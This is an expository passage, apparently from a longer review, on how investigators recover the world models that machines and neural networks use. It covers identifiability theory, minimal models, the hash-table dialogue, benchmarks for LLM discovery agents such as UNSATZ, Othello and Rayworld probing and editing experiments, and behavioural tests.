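The upper limit comes from the states that the learner can confuse. If two states produce the same summary, the learner makes the same prediction for both, so their answers to the target questions differ by at most $2L$. The states themselves then differ by at most $\omega(2L)$. Accurate prediction makes $L$ small, but this guarantees a small $R$ only if the target questions separate the possible states.

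States in different loops of the ring box can give the same readings on its one observed wire forever. So $\omega(0)$ is as large as it can be, and predicting those readings perfectly doesn't guarantee recovering any of the state. If the targets are instead the present values of all eight wires, perfect prediction does recover the state, because no two states agree on all eight values.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many questions are enough when the states form a simple family. They measure simplicity by a dimension, which is how fast the number of distinguishable states grows as the measurements become finer. Halving the part of the guaranteed error that comes from having too few questions takes 16 times as many questions in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in five. They proved that for some families no choice of questions does substantially better if it has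 to work for every learner.

They tested the theory on artificial systems whose full states they knew. In one, built from independent circles, a prediction error below about 0.006 guaranteed that the reconstruction was within about 0.064, on answers that range from −1 to 1. In another, whose states lay on a sphere, an error of about 0.10 guaranteed only 0.90, a bound too loose to be useful. They then used recordings from the brains of four rats. Nobody knows the true state of a rat's brain, so they used the internal state of a larger trained network as a stand-in. Training a smaller network to predict neural activity improved the reconstruction of this stand-in by about 0.024 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain was consistent across animals but small, and it shows only a closer match to another model.

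The investigator has to choose the questions, because the theorem does not specify them. If she hasn't thought to ask about some part of the object, two conditions that differ only in that part count as the same state by definition, and greater accuracy won't separate them.

### No single best model

A machine may have no single right model. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, studied this question to find efficient ways of building artificial worlds for testing AI agents before release. An agent interacts with its world only through its actions and the observations that follow. Rosas and colleagues call the probabilities connecting actions to observations an *interface*, and many different worlds can have the same interface. An agent whose only contact with the settled ring box was the one known wire could never tell it from a loop of four states, however intelligent the agent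 was.

Merging states that behave alike, which researchers call *bisimulation*, can make a world smaller. It doesn't always give the smallest possible world, and the result can depend on the starting world. Suppose a world has four states, no two of which behave alike, and the predictions from $z$ equal those from $x$ plus those from $y$ minus those from $w$. Merging can't remove any of these states, even though one is redundant.

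To remove $z$, the designer has to replace every move into it with a move into $x$ and $y$ with probability 1 each and into $w$ with probability −1. The model still gives correct probabilities for everything the agent observes. Rosas and colleagues show that allowing negative probabilities always makes it possible to reach the minimum number of states. But nobody can run such a world step by step and watch what happens, because nothing can happen with probability −1. The smallest model may therefore have no history that an investigator could inspect. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest model with ordinary probabilities.

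However, if we consider only models whose state depends on nothing but past actions and observations, merging equivalent states in any such model of a system gives the same smallest one, the *ε-transducer*, which extends the ε-machine to systems with inputs. It contains everything an agent could learn about the future through its interface, so it's a natural choice for studying what an agent might have learned. It generally has more states than the version with negative probabilities. It also discards every difference in the underlying world that the agent could never detect, such as the forager's position on the ring.

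Rosas and colleagues proved that a model of a world that responds to actions can't always be run backwards, for example to find out what led to an accident. It can be only if, given the state after a step, the probabilities for the state before it depend on no action other than the one taken at that step. A model without inputs can always be run backwards, but this gives only probabilities for earlier states. For example, if the ring box's forager has just reached the food and the counter is at 0, the forager may have come from either side, and even the full table of 256 transitions doesn't show which.

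## What if the investigator lacks the concepts the machine uses?

An investigator can have the ring box's complete transition table and still not notice the forager. But she knows what food is and what it means to walk towards something, so she could think of the right description. An online dialogue between two characters, Red and Blue, describes a hypothetical case without that advantage. Explorers find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can watch its memory switch on and off in complex patterns, but the program behind the patterns organises its data in a way that no human has ever thought of.

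Red and Blue can't describe an idea that nobody has had, so they instead discuss their friend Green, who has never heard of hash tables or anything like them. Green watches the memory of a computer that uses a hash table.

### How a hash table scatters the evidence

A *hash table* stores records so that a program can find any of them quickly. The program does some arithmetic on a record's name to get the number of the slot where the record belongs, so it doesn't have to search through a list.

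Here is a tiny version for three-letter words. The program turns the letters into numbers (a = 1, b = 2 and so on), multiplies the first by a number called the *seed*, and adds the other two. It then divides the total by the number of slots, and the remainder tells it which slot to use. If that slot is full, it uses the next free one. With a seed of 1 and eight slots numbered 0 to 7, "ant" gives 1 + 14 + 20 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 3. To find "ant" later, the program repeats the calculation and looks in slot 3. The table shows where five words end up if the program stores them in alphabetical order.

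| Word | Seed 1, 8 slots | Seed 2, 8 slots | Seed 1, 16 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ant | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| bee | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| cat | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| dog | 2 | 7 (6 was full) | 10 |
| pig | 1 (0 was full) | 0 | 0 |

Words stored next to each other have nothing in common. Some programming languages pick a new seed each time a program starts, and the second column shows that a new seed has moved every word. When a table fills up, the program usually copies everything into a bigger one, as in the third column. It may also put the whole table in a different part of memory on each run. An expert could recognise a hash table from these signs, especially the collisions and the sudden moves, and might work out the formula. Green sees only data that keeps moving for no visible reason.

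Red contrasts this with Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism. Faraday could handle magnets and wires and vary the forces directly until he knew them well, but Green has only a garbled trace, in the memory, of the thing to be understood.

### Testing ideas and having them

Blue suggests looking for correlations in the memory, or running familiar algorithms to see whether any of them produces similar data. Red objects that Green's search would still depend on the recordings. Green will drop any new idea that doesn't soon improve the predictions, and even the right idea may not do so. Suppose Green guesses that a word's letters determine its slot. This is the central insight, but at first it lets Green predict little except that a deleted word will probably return to its old slot. Green can't predict where a new word will go without also knowing the formula, the seed and the rule for full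 slots. The combination lock in the previous section posed the same problem, because five correct digits looked no better than none.

A computer could do the fitting instead, by searching for any program that predicts the next state of the memory. Red and Blue agree that such a program might work perfectly without helping Green understand the computation. Red tests understanding by asking whether Green could build a hash table from scratch, recognise one in a different machine, or teach somebody else to predict what it will do. A predictor fitted only to the first column of the table above would fail the second test as soon as the seed changed.

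Generating a hypothesis is therefore a separate task from testing it, and most methods for studying sealed machines generate hypotheses only in a fixed format. The L\* algorithm, for example, builds its own hypotheses, but always as a list of states and transitions. Applied to Green's computer, it would in principle produce an astronomically long list and would not label any part of it as a hash table.

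Red's alternative is to work on the problem that the mystery structure solves. Red stipulates that humans will eventually invent the aliens' structure themselves, probably because they work with computers and will run into a need for it. So Red advises Green to leave the memory alone for a while and program a computer to do something demanding. The advice can be more or less specific. "Do hard things" provides almost no hint, while "Apply a slow calculation to a long list full of duplicates, without repeating any work" would lead Green almost directly to the hash table. Red prefers something in between, such as making a computer very useful to a large business.

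This seems like good advice, but it has two weaknesses. First, several structures often solve the same problem. Green could deal with the duplicates by sorting the list, and would then go back to the memory with a wrong but testable idea. Second, the investigator needs some idea of what the machine is for. The Antikythera investigators had one because they knew Greek astronomy, but the ring box solves no problem at all. Even so, someone who had written a few simulations would know to look for stored positions and a rule that updates them.

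Green's task in the dialogue is also harder because Green can't use the computer normally. People who decode undocumented files, such as saved video games, usually enter a known value and see which bytes change. If Green could store and delete "ant" repeatedly, the word would return to the same slot each time, strongly suggesting that the word itself determines the slot. Red agrees that anyone who can use the keyboard and screen should. The restriction is there because Red is using the computer to talk about minds, and thinks recordings of neurons are as poor a starting point as the computer's memory. Red would rather people studied thinking by observing and deliberately changing their own.

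### Physics as the alien computer

Dmitry Vaintrob agrees with about half of the dialogue, but he replies in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* that people have already done what Red thinks is so hard. His example is physics, which he treats as the alien computer. It turned out to contain things nobody had expected, and he argues that physicists found them mainly by gathering data and adjusting theories they knew to be faulty.

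His example is quantum mechanics. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. Over the next 25 years physicists developed the old quantum theory, a set of rules about which orbits an electron may occupy. The rules agreed with many measurements, but physicists admitted that they didn't make sense. An atom gives off light when an electron drops from one orbit to another, so the energies of the light fit naturally in a table with a row for each starting orbit and a column for each final one. In hydrogen, the drop from the third orbit to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts (a unit of energy), and the drop from the second to the first releases 10.20. The direct drop from the third to the first releases their sum, 12.09.

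In 1925 Werner Heisenberg found a way to multiply such tables that respects these chains of jumps:

$$(AB)_{nm}=\sum_k A_{nk}B_{km}.$$

The entry for the jump from orbit $n$ to orbit $m$ is the sum of the contributions from every route through an intermediate orbit $k$. Under this rule, $AB$ and $BA$ can be different, which never happens with ordinary numbers. The new theory gave a single explanation for many things that the old one had handled with separate rules.

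Vaintrob calls his understanding of this history "somewhat cartoonish", and he leaves out Max Born, who recognised Heisenberg's rule as the one mathematicians already used for multiplying matrices. Other people had already developed the concept physicists needed, for other purposes, which fits Red's advice better than Vaintrob's.

Still, the example is good evidence that patient fitting can lead people to concepts they didn't start with. Vaintrob adds that physicists have often reached the same theory by different, equally untidy routes, so the order of their ideas can't have mattered much. He has since applied this approach to neural networks with Greenspan, Berman and colleagues in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026).

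But the reply doesn't fully answer Red, who accepts that ordinary science would succeed "in the very long run" and complains that it is slow. Physicists took 25 years to replace the old quantum theory with something better. They could also tell that their partial ideas were bringing them closer, because a wrong picture of the atom still gave the right colours of light for hydrogen, while Green's half-right guess about letters and slots gives very little sign of progress.

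Commenters on the post gave other reasons why physics may be an easy case. Physicists have almost unlimited data and can check a theory quickly. Physics also tends to be compositional, so understanding the parts lets you work out the whole, which is often untrue of neurons, genes or markets. Vaintrob replied that neural networks offer even more data and quicker checks, though he conceded that they are messier and harder to describe with elegant mathematics.

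### Agents that have to invent the model

*UNSATZ*, a benchmark by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), tests something close to this dispute. Its name comes from *ansatz*, physicists' word for the trial form of a model before its numbers are fitted. Most earlier tests of automated discovery supplied the variables or restricted the form of the answer. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), the most similar of them, an AI agent runs experiments to find the hidden force law of a world of moving particles.

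UNSATZ has 80 simulated systems, four from each of 20 domains such as ecology, chemical reactions and waves. A generator writes each system from a secret random seed, so no agent can have seen it before. In one ecology system, the agent can measure two populations and set the rate at which nutrients arrive. Nobody tells it that there are two hidden food stores, or that each population lives on one store and depletes the other's. The agent, which is a language model, then works as follows:

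1. It buys experiments from a limited budget. It can start the populations at different sizes, suddenly add to one, or hold one fixed. For a high price it can read a hidden variable at one moment, if there is one.
2. It writes a model as a short program that lists the variables, including any hidden ones, and gives an equation for each.
3. A fitting routine chooses the model's coefficients and reports how closely it matches the data.
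4. The agent revises the model and submits it. Only the last submission counts.

A simple model might look like this:

$$\dot x = -ax + b\,\frac{z^2}{k^2+z^2},\qquad \dot z = u - cz - xz.$$

Here $x$ is a measured population, $z$ is a hidden food store, $u$ is the supply rate, and the dots stand for rates of change. The population dies at rate $a$ and grows faster with more food, up to a maximum rate of $b$. The agent has to come up with $z$ and the shape of every term. The fitting routine then finds $a$, $b$, $c$, $k$ and the initial amount of food.

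The hidden tests use starting conditions outside the normal range, interventions the agent may not have had the budget for, and runs up to ten times the standard length. For systems without built-in randomness, a model passes if its error on the worst group of tests is less than a tenth of the system's variation. Of the 80 systems, GPT 6 Astra solved 48, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven language models each solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, Astra solved 39, while nine conventional methods for finding equations solved 14 between them.

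### Was the data or the idea missing?

For each of the 490 failures, Ji and colleagues fitted the coefficients of the true model to data from the agent's experiments. The fitted model passed the hidden tests in 268 cases. In another 180, it passed only when the fitting started from the correct coefficients, so the data was adequate but the fitting routine had failed to find those coefficients. In the remaining 42, the experiments were inadequate.

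They also swapped models and data between agents. In systems that Astra had solved, its model passed in 193 of 210 cases when refitted to data from a failing agent's experiments. The failing agents' models passed in only 11 of 197 cases when refitted to Astra's data.

So the failing agents mostly lacked the right model. A better thinker might not have found it from the same data either, because data can be enough to fit the right model but not to rule out others. On the systems without randomness, about half of the failing models that ran properly matched the agent's own data closely and went wrong only outside it.

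One case shows Red's worry in action. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model of an ecology system and cut the error on its data by 76 percent. Its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest supply rate, the new equation for the second population was

$$\dot b=-0.427\,b+0.441\,b^2,$$

which makes the population grow without limit once $b$ exceeds 0.97. None of the runs it had bought at that rate went so high, so the fit gave no warning. Across the benchmark, agents submitted more than one model in 510 attempts, and in 235 of these the last model predicted worse than an earlier one. This turned a success into a failure only seven times, though, so it explains few of the failures.

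### Knowing the variables is not enough

The hidden variables must have been only part of the difficulty. When Ji and colleagues gave four of the agents 18 systems a second time, with every hidden variable measured throughout, the agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8. The same agents had succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts on systems that never had hidden variables (excluding the networks).

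The main reason seems to be that a list of variables doesn't contain the equations connecting them. In one network of twelve nodes, Astra and DeepSeek both identified all sixteen connections. Astra made each influence level off as the difference between two nodes grew, using the function $\tanh(x_j-x_i)$, and passed. DeepSeek made the influence proportional to the difference, and its error was ten times as large. The two formulas are hard to tell apart when the difference is small. At a difference of 0.2 they give 0.197 and 0.2, but at 2 they give 0.96 and 2. The hidden tests start the nodes much further from zero than ordinary experiments do.

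Experience with a related system helped. Ji and colleagues built four groups of systems in which a first system and a related one share a mechanism, meaning one piece of an equation, attached to different variables in each. Agents that had a correct program for the first system solved the related one in 15 of 42 attempts, and agents without one in 5 of 64. On a control system that lacked the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. The first comparison slightly favours able agents, since six of the 42 attempts used programs that the agents had worked out themselves. Agents given the true program succeeded in 10 of 36 attempts, against 4 of 35 for agents given nothing. These results modestly support Red's advice to learn an idea on one problem and bring it to another, although most attempts failed even when the agents had the idea.

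### Noticing that there is something to explain

Agents in UNSATZ know that they have a system to explain. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell the agents even this. They put twelve language models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and asked them only to explore. One version of the room had normal physics, and 14 others each had one altered law. Only GPT-6-Astra made supported discoveries in the altered rooms, in 16.7 percent of its runs there. When Yang and colleagues told it that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 28.6 percent of its runs.

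In one room, a force drives the red ball north, but any push or throw pauses the force for ten units of time. Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one started moving by itself. It postponed its planned collision test to investigate, and found the law. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan.

A separate model graded each report on whether it stated the law correctly and whether experiments supported everything in it. Experiments fully supported 97.6 percent of Astra's reports, but only 19 percent stated the law correctly, so Astra was much better at testing hypotheses than at finding the right one. Claude-Opus-5 stated the right law almost as often, in 16.7 percent of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. One unsupported claim was enough to fail a report, so this doesn't mean its experiments were useless.

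### A language that already contains the answer

All of these agents had help that Green lacked. UNSATZ gives every agent the grammar its generator used to write the systems. The grammar includes arithmetic and a short list of functions, including powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines and switches that flip at a threshold. For some kinds of system, it also has a few additions, such as delays. No model may have more than 16 coefficients. The agent can always write down the right answer in this grammar, as if Green had a manual that listed the hash table. The altered rooms are similar, because anyone can state their laws in familiar terms such as attraction and delay.

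Agents could also pass the tests without using the hidden system's concepts. Of the 230 models that passed, only six had the same terms as the true model, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden variables. In 105 cases, the true model used an exponential, a logarithm, a sine or the levelling-off function $\tanh$, and the agent's model contained neither that function nor any other that could express it exactly. The benchmark rightly accepts such models because it tests prediction. Someone looking for a simulated world has to be more careful, since a model that passes every test may still describe two hidden food stores where the machine has one.

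## How do researchers test for a world they already know inside a neural network?

Researchers who already have a description of a world can compare the world's true state at each step with a network's activity. In the best-known search of this kind, researchers studied a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the squares where discs were placed, so a reader has to replay every capture up to a given move to find a disc's colour at that point.

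Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to continue such lists with a legal move. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can move, and nothing in the data indicated that the squares formed a grid. After the model trained on 20 million random games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

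They then trained probes, small models that predict a chosen variable from a network's activity. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty at least a fifth of the time. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it. They adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's most likely moves, and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The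 second result is more impressive, because the network could not have learned its answers for those boards from examples.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, read up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly. The best linear probe for black and white managed 75 percent. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. The disc is black if

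$$t \times m = +1,$$

and white otherwise. A weighted sum of $t$ and $m$ can't calculate their product, so a linear probe can read each of them but not the colour. (A linear probe would fail on the ring box for the same reason, wherever a hidden bit is the parity of two or more wires.) With the right labels, editing became much simpler too. Adding a single vector to the activity at each layer changed a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors per position, and another vector erased a disc, with 0.02.

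Li and colleagues knew all the rules of Othello, but they still described the board differently from how the network represented it. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network didn't represent the board at all.

The board doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to use simpler rules, such as whether discs belonging to the player about to move surround a square. Edits to the board inside the network still worked late in the game, so the network probably combines the board with shortcuts. The basic finding also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*,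 Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features.

### Why a readable board may be an unused one

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can learn things the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Linear probes identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and predicted the random labels with 71.2 percent accuracy. They could learn the random labels only by memorising words, so high accuracy on parts of speech is less informative about the network than it looks.

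A network can also carry information that it doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes probes that reliably recovered grammatical properties from networks that had no way to use those properties for their task. In an artificial test, probes could even recover a property that varied at random. To check whether a network uses the information, researchers can change or remove it and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a finer version of the test, which splits a network's activity into many separate features. Only some of the features that a probe relied on also affected the network's output. Deleting those features changed the output much more often than deleting an equal number that only the probe used.

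### Conditions for having a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, whose robot vacuum cleaner appeared in the first section, turned these worries into a checklist. They split a network at some middle layer. The world $w$ produces data $\alpha(w)$, the early layers $f_1$ turn the data into internal activity, and the later layers $f_2$ turn the activity into an output. The activity contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$ such that

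$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

for every state of the world, where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of that state. For the Othello network, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves, $\varphi(w)$ is the board in terms of mine and theirs, and $g$ is the linear probe. In practice the two sides only have to match approximately.

This definition lets in many trivial cases, so they added further conditions:

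- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the data. This is easy to get wrong. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that, for a typical system with $n$ variables, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the whole state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. A network that merely stored its recent inputs could therefore appear to have discovered hidden variables.
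- The model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. If the task is to judge whether a review is positive, finding that judgement inside the network is no surprise.
- The model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. In a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, researchers found one neuron that followed the writer's mood. When they fixed it at 0 the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at 1 it wrote positive ones. The neuron did not determine each character, but it did determine the tone.

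A *local* world model meets the conditions only for some states of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that a local model is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. They let the investigator decide which functions count as simple, and that choice can affect the answer.

### From reading a world to setting it

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, October 2026) tested how *decodability* relates to *editability*. Decodability is how well a variable can be read from a network, and editability is whether rewriting that variable produces the output that the changed world would produce. The researchers used the same network design, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and varied only the world that each network learned. Every trained network predicted its world almost as well as possible, so weak prediction can't explain any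 of the differences between them.

Four of the worlds were versions of Othello. In the standard game, a move captures 2.2 discs on average. The second version lets players place a disc on any square next to one of their own discs, and captures are much rarer. The third uses the second version's placement rule but has no captures. The fourth uses the standard placement rule without captures. In this version, each square gets the same colour in every game, forming a chequered pattern, and only the order in which the squares are filled changes.

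The other worlds were versions of *Rayworld*, in which two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area. An observer at one edge sends out a fan of 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits none. The network receives one row of 128 numbers per frame and predicts the next row. It receives no distances, but a nearer disc covers more rays. An edit moves one disc to a new place.

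Brodjian and colleagues fitted three editors to ordinary pairs of world states and network activity, without showing any of them the output that an edit should produce:

- *Pseudoinverse injection* makes the smallest change to the activity that moves a linear probe's reading to the edited state.
- *Gradient steering* adjusts the activity in 100 small steps to bring a non-linear probe's reading closer to the edited state, much as Li and colleagues had done.
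- An *inverse map* is a small network trained in the opposite direction from a probe. It takes a world state and produces the activity that should go with it, which then replaces the real activity at one layer.

They scored each edit on the part of the output that it ought to change. Let $d_{\text{new}}$ be the distance from the network's prediction to what the edited world would show next, and $d_{\text{old}}$ the distance to what the original world would show. Then

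$$\text{edit index}=\frac{d_{\text{old}}-d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}+d_{\text{new}}}.$$

If the prediction is nine times closer to the edited world than to the original, the index is $(9-1)/(9+1)=0.8$. With no edit, it is between about $-0.9$ and $-1$. An edit could move a disc correctly but ruin the rest of the picture, so a second measure, *edit fidelity*, gives the fraction of the whole output's error that the edit removes. Brodjian and colleagues counted an editor as successful if its index reached 0.4 and its fidelity reached 0.25.

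The first two columns of numbers below show how well a linear probe could read the state, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than ignoring the network. The other columns show the edit index.

| World | Read from raw inputs | Read from trained network | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
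| Adjacent placement, captures | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no captures | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no captures | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.31 | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |

Of the boards in the Othello games, probes read only one perfectly, and no editor could change it. Probes also read this board perfectly in an untrained network, so it fails the "learned" condition. A disc on a given square always has the same colour, so the network only needs to track which squares are full. Its training games never show what would happen if a disc had the other colour, so the network has not learned how to respond to an edit that switches the colour.

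The version with adjacent placement and no captures is harder to explain, because legal moves there do depend on colour. An inverse map fitted only to step 20 succeeded on the same boards, with an index of +0.86, even though no game could reach a board with a single switched disc. Unreachable boards therefore don't explain why the other edits failed. The step-20 map also worked at nearby steps when the same player was to move, but failed whenever it was the other player's turn. The network apparently represents the colours in a form that changes from step to step.

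### What the inverse map writes

After pseudoinverse injection in Rayworld, the linear probe decodes the disc at its new position, as intended, but the network still predicts the next frame with the disc at its old position. The inverse map moves the disc in the prediction, even though the map accounts for only about a third of the variation in the activity it replaces.

Brodjian and colleagues explained this by editing at different depths. In standard Othello, the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth layers, and cutting off the last two layers' access to earlier moves hardly affected the predictions. The network seems to assemble the board by about its middle layers, then use it to work out the legal moves. They found no similar midpoint in Rayworld. When they fed the activity at each depth straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after three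 layers and most of it after five. The inverse map started to work at about the same depth, so the map seems to work by writing a partly drawn next frame into the network, rather than the positions of two discs on a plane.

As in Othello, choosing a better target for the probe helped. In a version with eight rays, gradient steering scored −0.07 when the target was a disc's coordinates, between +0.35 and +0.39 when it was a cell in an evenly spaced grid, and +0.59 when the cells grouped positions that look the same to the observer.

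Their explanation uses causal states, which are groups of histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. A network that predicts well has to separate histories in different causal states, but finer distinctions don't improve its predictions. Captures in standard Othello are complicated, so there is probably no summary of the game much simpler than the board. In Rayworld, an observer that never moves only has to predict one view, which it can do by shifting and redrawing recent frames.

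This led to the prediction that if the network had to be ready for many possible views, more histories would have different futures, and its internal state should become more like the true positions. Brodjian and colleagues rendered each frame from a new viewpoint, which the network received only after its internal state was fixed. With eight rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection on coordinates, and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. The benefit disappeared when the drawing step had access to the whole history. Showing five fixed viewpoints together didn't help either, because the network then never had to prepare for an unknown view.

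The experiment is good evidence for the general idea, but causal states can't be the whole explanation, because they determine which histories a network must distinguish but not how it stores the result. With 128 rays, a non-linear probe could read the positions at 0.97 (0.95 before any training), so most of the information was there in a form that the probe-based editors couldn't use. Changing viewpoints also helped much less with 128 rays, where neither probe-based editor reached the threshold for success.

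All these scores are for a single prediction. On a small set of cases in 128-ray Rayworld, an inverse-map edit scored +0.61 at first, but one frame later the disc was back on its old path, with an index of −0.63. The network is a transformer, which processes its whole history again at every step, and the history still contained the old path. The edit lasted only when the researchers also rebuilt the earlier frames to match it. The first section's definition of a simulated world requires variables that the computation holds and advances. A transformer's internal board or picture doesn't meet that definition by itself, because the network recomputes it at every step, so the record of past inputs has to count as part of the simulated world.

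### Tests that use only behaviour

Some tests don't require access to the network's activity. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two such tests on the Myhill–Nerode idea that two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. The *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same true state. The *distinction* test checks whether, given two histories that lead to different states, the network finds the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

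A program can score well on ordinary accuracy without telling positions apart. In a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full, every column is legal until it fills up. If the columns are tall, a program that picks one of the seven at random nearly always makes a legal move. But it treats all positions alike, so it scores zero on finding continuations that are legal from one position but not another. One difficulty with this test is that real networks give every continuation some probability, so the investigator must choose a threshold above which a continuation counts as allowed.

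*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, February 2026) avoided the threshold by searching for illegal moves by 24 networks trained on chess games. On ordinary test games, the best networks made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time. An adversary then played white against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in at least 97 percent of games against every network trained on random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39 percent of games, but this rose to 86 percent when the games began with 60 random legal moves. Many of the networks also became very unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, even though the rules stay the same.

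A network fails this test if it makes a single illegal move, which is a stricter standard than anyone would apply to a human player. The experiments also showed that a network can hold correct information about the board without using it to choose a move. Balogh and Jelasity used a linear probe to read the chessboard from each network's last layer, and had another adversary choose moves that would make this reading as wrong as possible. When the network trained on human games made an illegal move under this attack, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in about four cases out of five.

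They concluded that the boards had no causal role in most of the networks. That conclusion may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer. In Othello, editing the board worked in the middle layers but failed in the later ones, where the network had presumably already used it. A chess network might also use a board in earlier layers and retain a readable copy that no longer affects its output.

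*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) later introduced the *inductive bias probe*, which tests which assumptions a trained network applies to a new task. The probe gives the network a small amount of data on the task and examines how it extrapolates. Vafa and colleagues applied it to a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to predict the right forces. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a law that made no physical sense.

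This shows that a network can predict orbits well without having learned Newtonian mechanics, but it doesn't show that the network had no world model. Planets follow nearly regular ellipses, and someone can continue an ellipse without knowing about forces. The makers of the Antikythera mechanism used gears to predict the Moon's position without a theory of gravity. The test can reject one world model, and the investigator then has to propose others.

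### Physics inside video models

Researchers have extended these methods to networks that process video, where the world is much richer and nobody has a complete list of its variables. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. They used pairs of clips in which one showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In the early layers, probes could barely tell the clips apart. Their accuracy rose sharply to 85 to 95 percent about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output.

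The researchers used clips of a rolling ball to test specific variables. Probes could read the ball's speed from the first layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. The direction was spread over 40 to 50 dimensions, which hardly overlapped with the ones that separated possible from impossible clips. A conventional physics engine, a program that simulates moving objects, would instead store the direction as a couple of numbers that every other calculation could use. Changing the network's activity along one probe's axis left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from its target, but changing it along all the probes' axes brought the error below half a degree.

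Joseph and colleagues took this as evidence against a compact physics engine inside the network. Their evidence on how the network stores direction is good, but their edits are weaker evidence that the network uses it, because they judged the edits by what a probe read afterwards. Pseudoinverse injection would have passed the same test in Rayworld, where it changed the probe's reading but didn't move the predicted disc. A separate experiment is more convincing evidence that the network uses direction. When the researchers suppressed the network's short-range comparisons between nearby patches of video at that depth, readings of direction collapsed and impossible clips became much harder to detect, but recognition of still images hardly changed.

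In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They ran this process backwards, from a real clip to noise, and recorded the model's activity along the way. Linear probes on the best of three models separated possible from impossible clips with 81 percent accuracy. Probes on the compressed video that the model takes as input scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. Linear readings also recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity nearly as well.

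In the 30-layer model with the highest accuracy, probes read plausibility best around layer 22, but adding noise to layers 3 to 5 did the most damage to the plausibility of the generated video. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the network establishes the physics early and that the physics becomes easy to read only later. They also measured the damage with a probe, and they acknowledge that this measure may carry the probe's biases.

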